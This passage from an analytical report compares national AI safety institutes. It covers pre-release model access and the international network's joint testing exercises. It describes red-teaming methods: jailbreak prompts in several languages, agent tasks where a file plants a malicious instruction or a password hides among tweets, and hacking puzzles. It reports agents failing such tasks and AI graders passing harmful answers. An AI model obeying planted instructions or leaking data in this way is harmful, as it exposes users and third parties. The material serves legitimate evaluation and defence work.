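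The EU's legal powers may even have made early access harder. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, but there is no public sign that it gave the model to the AI Office, which, unlike ENISA, can fine it under the AI Act. Anthropic may have been wary of its regulator. But ENISA was also the natural recipient for a cyber defence programme, and OpenAI's offer to the Commission shows that not every developer was deterred.

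### British expertise and European law

The UK institute's skills had not changed, but it lost part of its access on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The institute had recently criticised the behaviour of Anthropic's agents, but that may not explain the decision, because it had also criticised OpenAI's agents and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time.

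A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's reason, "Because they're American companies". The official added that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The 17-day interruption is counted from about the time of that report, so it excludes the previous three weeks, when the UK institute already lacked Mythos 5.1.

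After access resumed in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that testing would continue. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, is more pessimistic. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". The October agreement is slight evidence against his view, though reaching it took personal diplomacy.

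The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, by contrast, argued from the loss of Mythos 5.1 that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In August Narayan had defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The EU's experience is a reason for caution about mandatory testing. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, five weeks before ENISA began testing Mythos 5. Those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations, but ENISA still did not have Mythos 5.1, and the Commission has not announced an order requiring Anthropic to provide it.

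## Joint testing and whether the bodies are becoming alike

Agreements between governments did little to give Japan, Singapore or Canada early access to unreleased models. Joint testing doesn't require that access, because institutes can practise on models that are already available. They have run three joint exercises since 2024, using shared software and common grading rules. If the six bodies are losing their national character, it should be visible first in joint testing.

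### The international network

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. All six bodies belong to it, along with those of Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea. The US was its first chair.

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

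The network still had all ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and issued its first common guidance. Pairs of members also cooperate directly. Japan's and South Korea's institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*).

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
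| Pilot, late 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | 14, in one benchmark |
| Safeguards across languages, 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 10 |
| Agents: fraud and data leakage, 2025 | Singapore | Two, unnamed | 156 per language | 9 |
| Agents: cyberattacks, 2025 | UK | Two, unnamed | 119 hacking puzzles | Not varied |

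### One model, three scores

The pilot tested the three teams more than the model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams knowingly chose old, easy benchmarks to see whether they would get the same results.

On school mathematics problems, the model at first scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the US, although the American and Singaporean teams had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way their software picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

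The gap was larger on a reading test, where the model scored 73.3 in Britain's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. The American score was higher because the team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, not because of faulty code. That score was closer to the model's best performance, which an institute worried about a skilled attacker needs to know. The other two were closer to its performance with basic instructions, which may be what an institute advising ordinary businesses needs. Institutes with different mandates could therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

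### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. An early summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders. The full report, Vij, Chua and colleagues' *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), names only Singapore as leader. The US did not take part in this exercise or the next.

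The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them through Moonshot, its own testing software. An AI model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language graded them. The human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

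The human and AI graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the AI grader accepted an answer because it included a warning, and the human grader rejected it because its details would help the user do what they had asked about. For example, one user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would require.

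### Testing AI agents

The third exercise covered agents and was the network's largest so far, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

In Singapore's half, some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction. A third group contained a hidden risk, such as a list of tweets to post that included a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move. On average across languages, the larger model passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller one passed 23%.

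Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the third group, could not use its tools. In Farsi, which Canada's team graded, the agents sometimes seemed safer than in English when they met a malicious instruction, but the team suspected that this was because they were less able to carry it out. If so, they could become less safe as their Farsi improves.

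Two AI models also graded the agents. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. When a task told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the AI graders classed the request as harmless.

Disagreement on this scale can change a result substantially. Suppose human graders pass 46 of 100 tasks and an AI grader disagrees with them on 25, passing 20 that they failed and failing 5 that they passed. The AI grader's pass rate would be 61%, compared with 46% for the human graders.

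Disagreement was higher than in the second exercise, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different. The organisers also kept the AI's grades off the human graders' main sheet this time, to avoid influencing them. If the AI's grades had influenced the earlier graders, the second exercise would have understated the disagreement.

Britain's half dealt with hacking. The UK institute, the AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two public sets of puzzles, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. In one set of runs, the models solved about 68% and 57% of the easier puzzles but about 10% and 8% of the harder ones. Doubling the amount of text a model could process made almost no difference.

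Faults in the test mattered more. On the easier set, a keyword search found signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file or a lost connection, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models may therefore have been more capable than their scores indicated. Underestimating them would be a serious error for a body whose job is to warn about dangerous abilities.

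### National subjects and shared methods

The subjects members worked on largely matched their work at home. Singapore led on languages and data leakage, and Britain led on cyberattacks. Japan's National Institute of Informatics had developed one of the test sets for the second exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third. When Singapore's team translated them into Hindi, it replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service used in Kenya, with Airtel Money.

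The AI Office fits this pattern less well. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that it was one of the three bodies that ran the cyber tests, although European product law would suggest that it should check companies' documents instead. Its staff did much the same work as their British counterparts.

Within each half of the exercise, most members followed the leader's method. Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot and wrote the instructions for graders. The British half used a statistical tool developed by the UK institute and concepts from Inspect, the institute's software. The US did not take part, but the exercise used the US centre's versions of the hacking agents and one set of puzzles.

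The participants did not always choose this common method jointly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the second exercise as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya graded answers in Kiswahili but did not choose the models or define the measures, and no record shows that it had a right to repeat the tests. The criticism is fair for that exercise, though Kenya had more influence on the third. Japan and Australia ran some tests of their own in the second exercise, and France and South Korea tried variations in the third. Differences in money and staff probably affected who led as much as regulatory tradition did.

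### Common guidance

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, including that evaluations need a clear purpose and that others should in principle be able to repeat them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions they had not agreed on.

*Best Practice* (2026), the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes into more detail. It draws mainly on the US centre's draft guide to benchmarks, along with British advice on getting a model to show its full ability and Singapore's starter kit for testing applications. It gives Inspect and Moonshot as examples of suitable software.

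One recommendation is to keep the questions used for improving a test separate from those used for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for first trials and 146 for adjusting the instructions, then report a score from the last 50. The network treats these proportions as a rule of thumb. Separating the questions prevents the evaluator from tuning the test to those used for the final score, but it makes that score less precise. If the model answered 80% of the 50 questions correctly, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points.

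The guidance covers only tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves out most work on agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. These areas include much of what the UK institute and the US centre do. The members plan to work on agents next.

The institutes also divided up the open questions in a familiar way. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole applications, as Singapore's companies had been doing since 2025. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada wrote about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to prioritize when resources are short.

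### The same score under different mandates

The UK institute, the US centre and the AI Office can use the same testing method and still have very different mandates. Suppose all three run the same hacking test on a new model and get a score of 60%. The UK institute can warn the company and ministers. The US centre can pass the result to other agencies, but the NSA's director decides whether the order of June 2026 covers the model. The Commission can use the result to build a case for requiring safeguards.

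The common guidance does little to narrow this difference because it does not cover how to interpret results. Even its advice on method has different legal weight in different places. It notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. This is good practice for an evaluator in Singapore, but a developer that has signed the Code has committed to meeting this requirement and may have to satisfy a regulator that can fine it.

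American secrecy is harder to reconcile with the February agreement on repeatable tests. Some secrecy is compatible with it. In its paper for the network, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada accepts that evaluators should withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break safeguards. But the US also keeps its threshold for covered models secret, so even a friendly government may not know what a designation means. The June pause on the US centre's public reports also left other members with less to compare.

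The members also describe the purpose of their cooperation differently. Britain emphasises trust and wider use of AI. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American account of the same agreement, the US centre promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" and counter authoritarian influence.

Some disagreements concern what counts as harm. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poetry, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was lawful there. In the agent tests, graders disagreed over whether an agent could send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Institutes that share test questions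 for such cases cannot always use the same answer key.

The names are weak evidence of convergence. Britain, the US and the network have dropped "safety", but Japan, Singapore and Canada have kept it, and the AI Office never had it. Australia contributed to the guidance through its AI Safety Institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). If the smaller members were copying Britain and the US, more of them would probably have changed their names by now.

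### Borrowing after the mandates were set

The exercises provide direct evidence of borrowing, which similarities between founding documents could not. Members used each other's code, test sets and grading instructions, and the reports record where these came from. The borrowing went in several directions, and Singapore both supplied and received material. Much of it looks more like learning than imitation in Shipan and Volden's sense, because the teams compared results, found mistakes and changed their methods.

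But the exercises provide little evidence of why governments gave these bodies their mandates. When the pilot began in October 2024, five of the six bodies already existed and Canada had announced the sixth. Agreement on methods was also the network's stated aim, so some agreement is unsurprising. The exercises also did not test powers or privileged access, since the participants mostly used open-weight models and public benchmarks.

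The partnership Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 may offer a better test of imitation. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Staff who move may bring their priorities as well as the methods that DiMaggio and Powell had in mind. If Canada's new laboratory then concentrated on cyberattacks and weapons while funding for courts and minority dialects shrank, Canada would have imitated the mandate as well as the methods.
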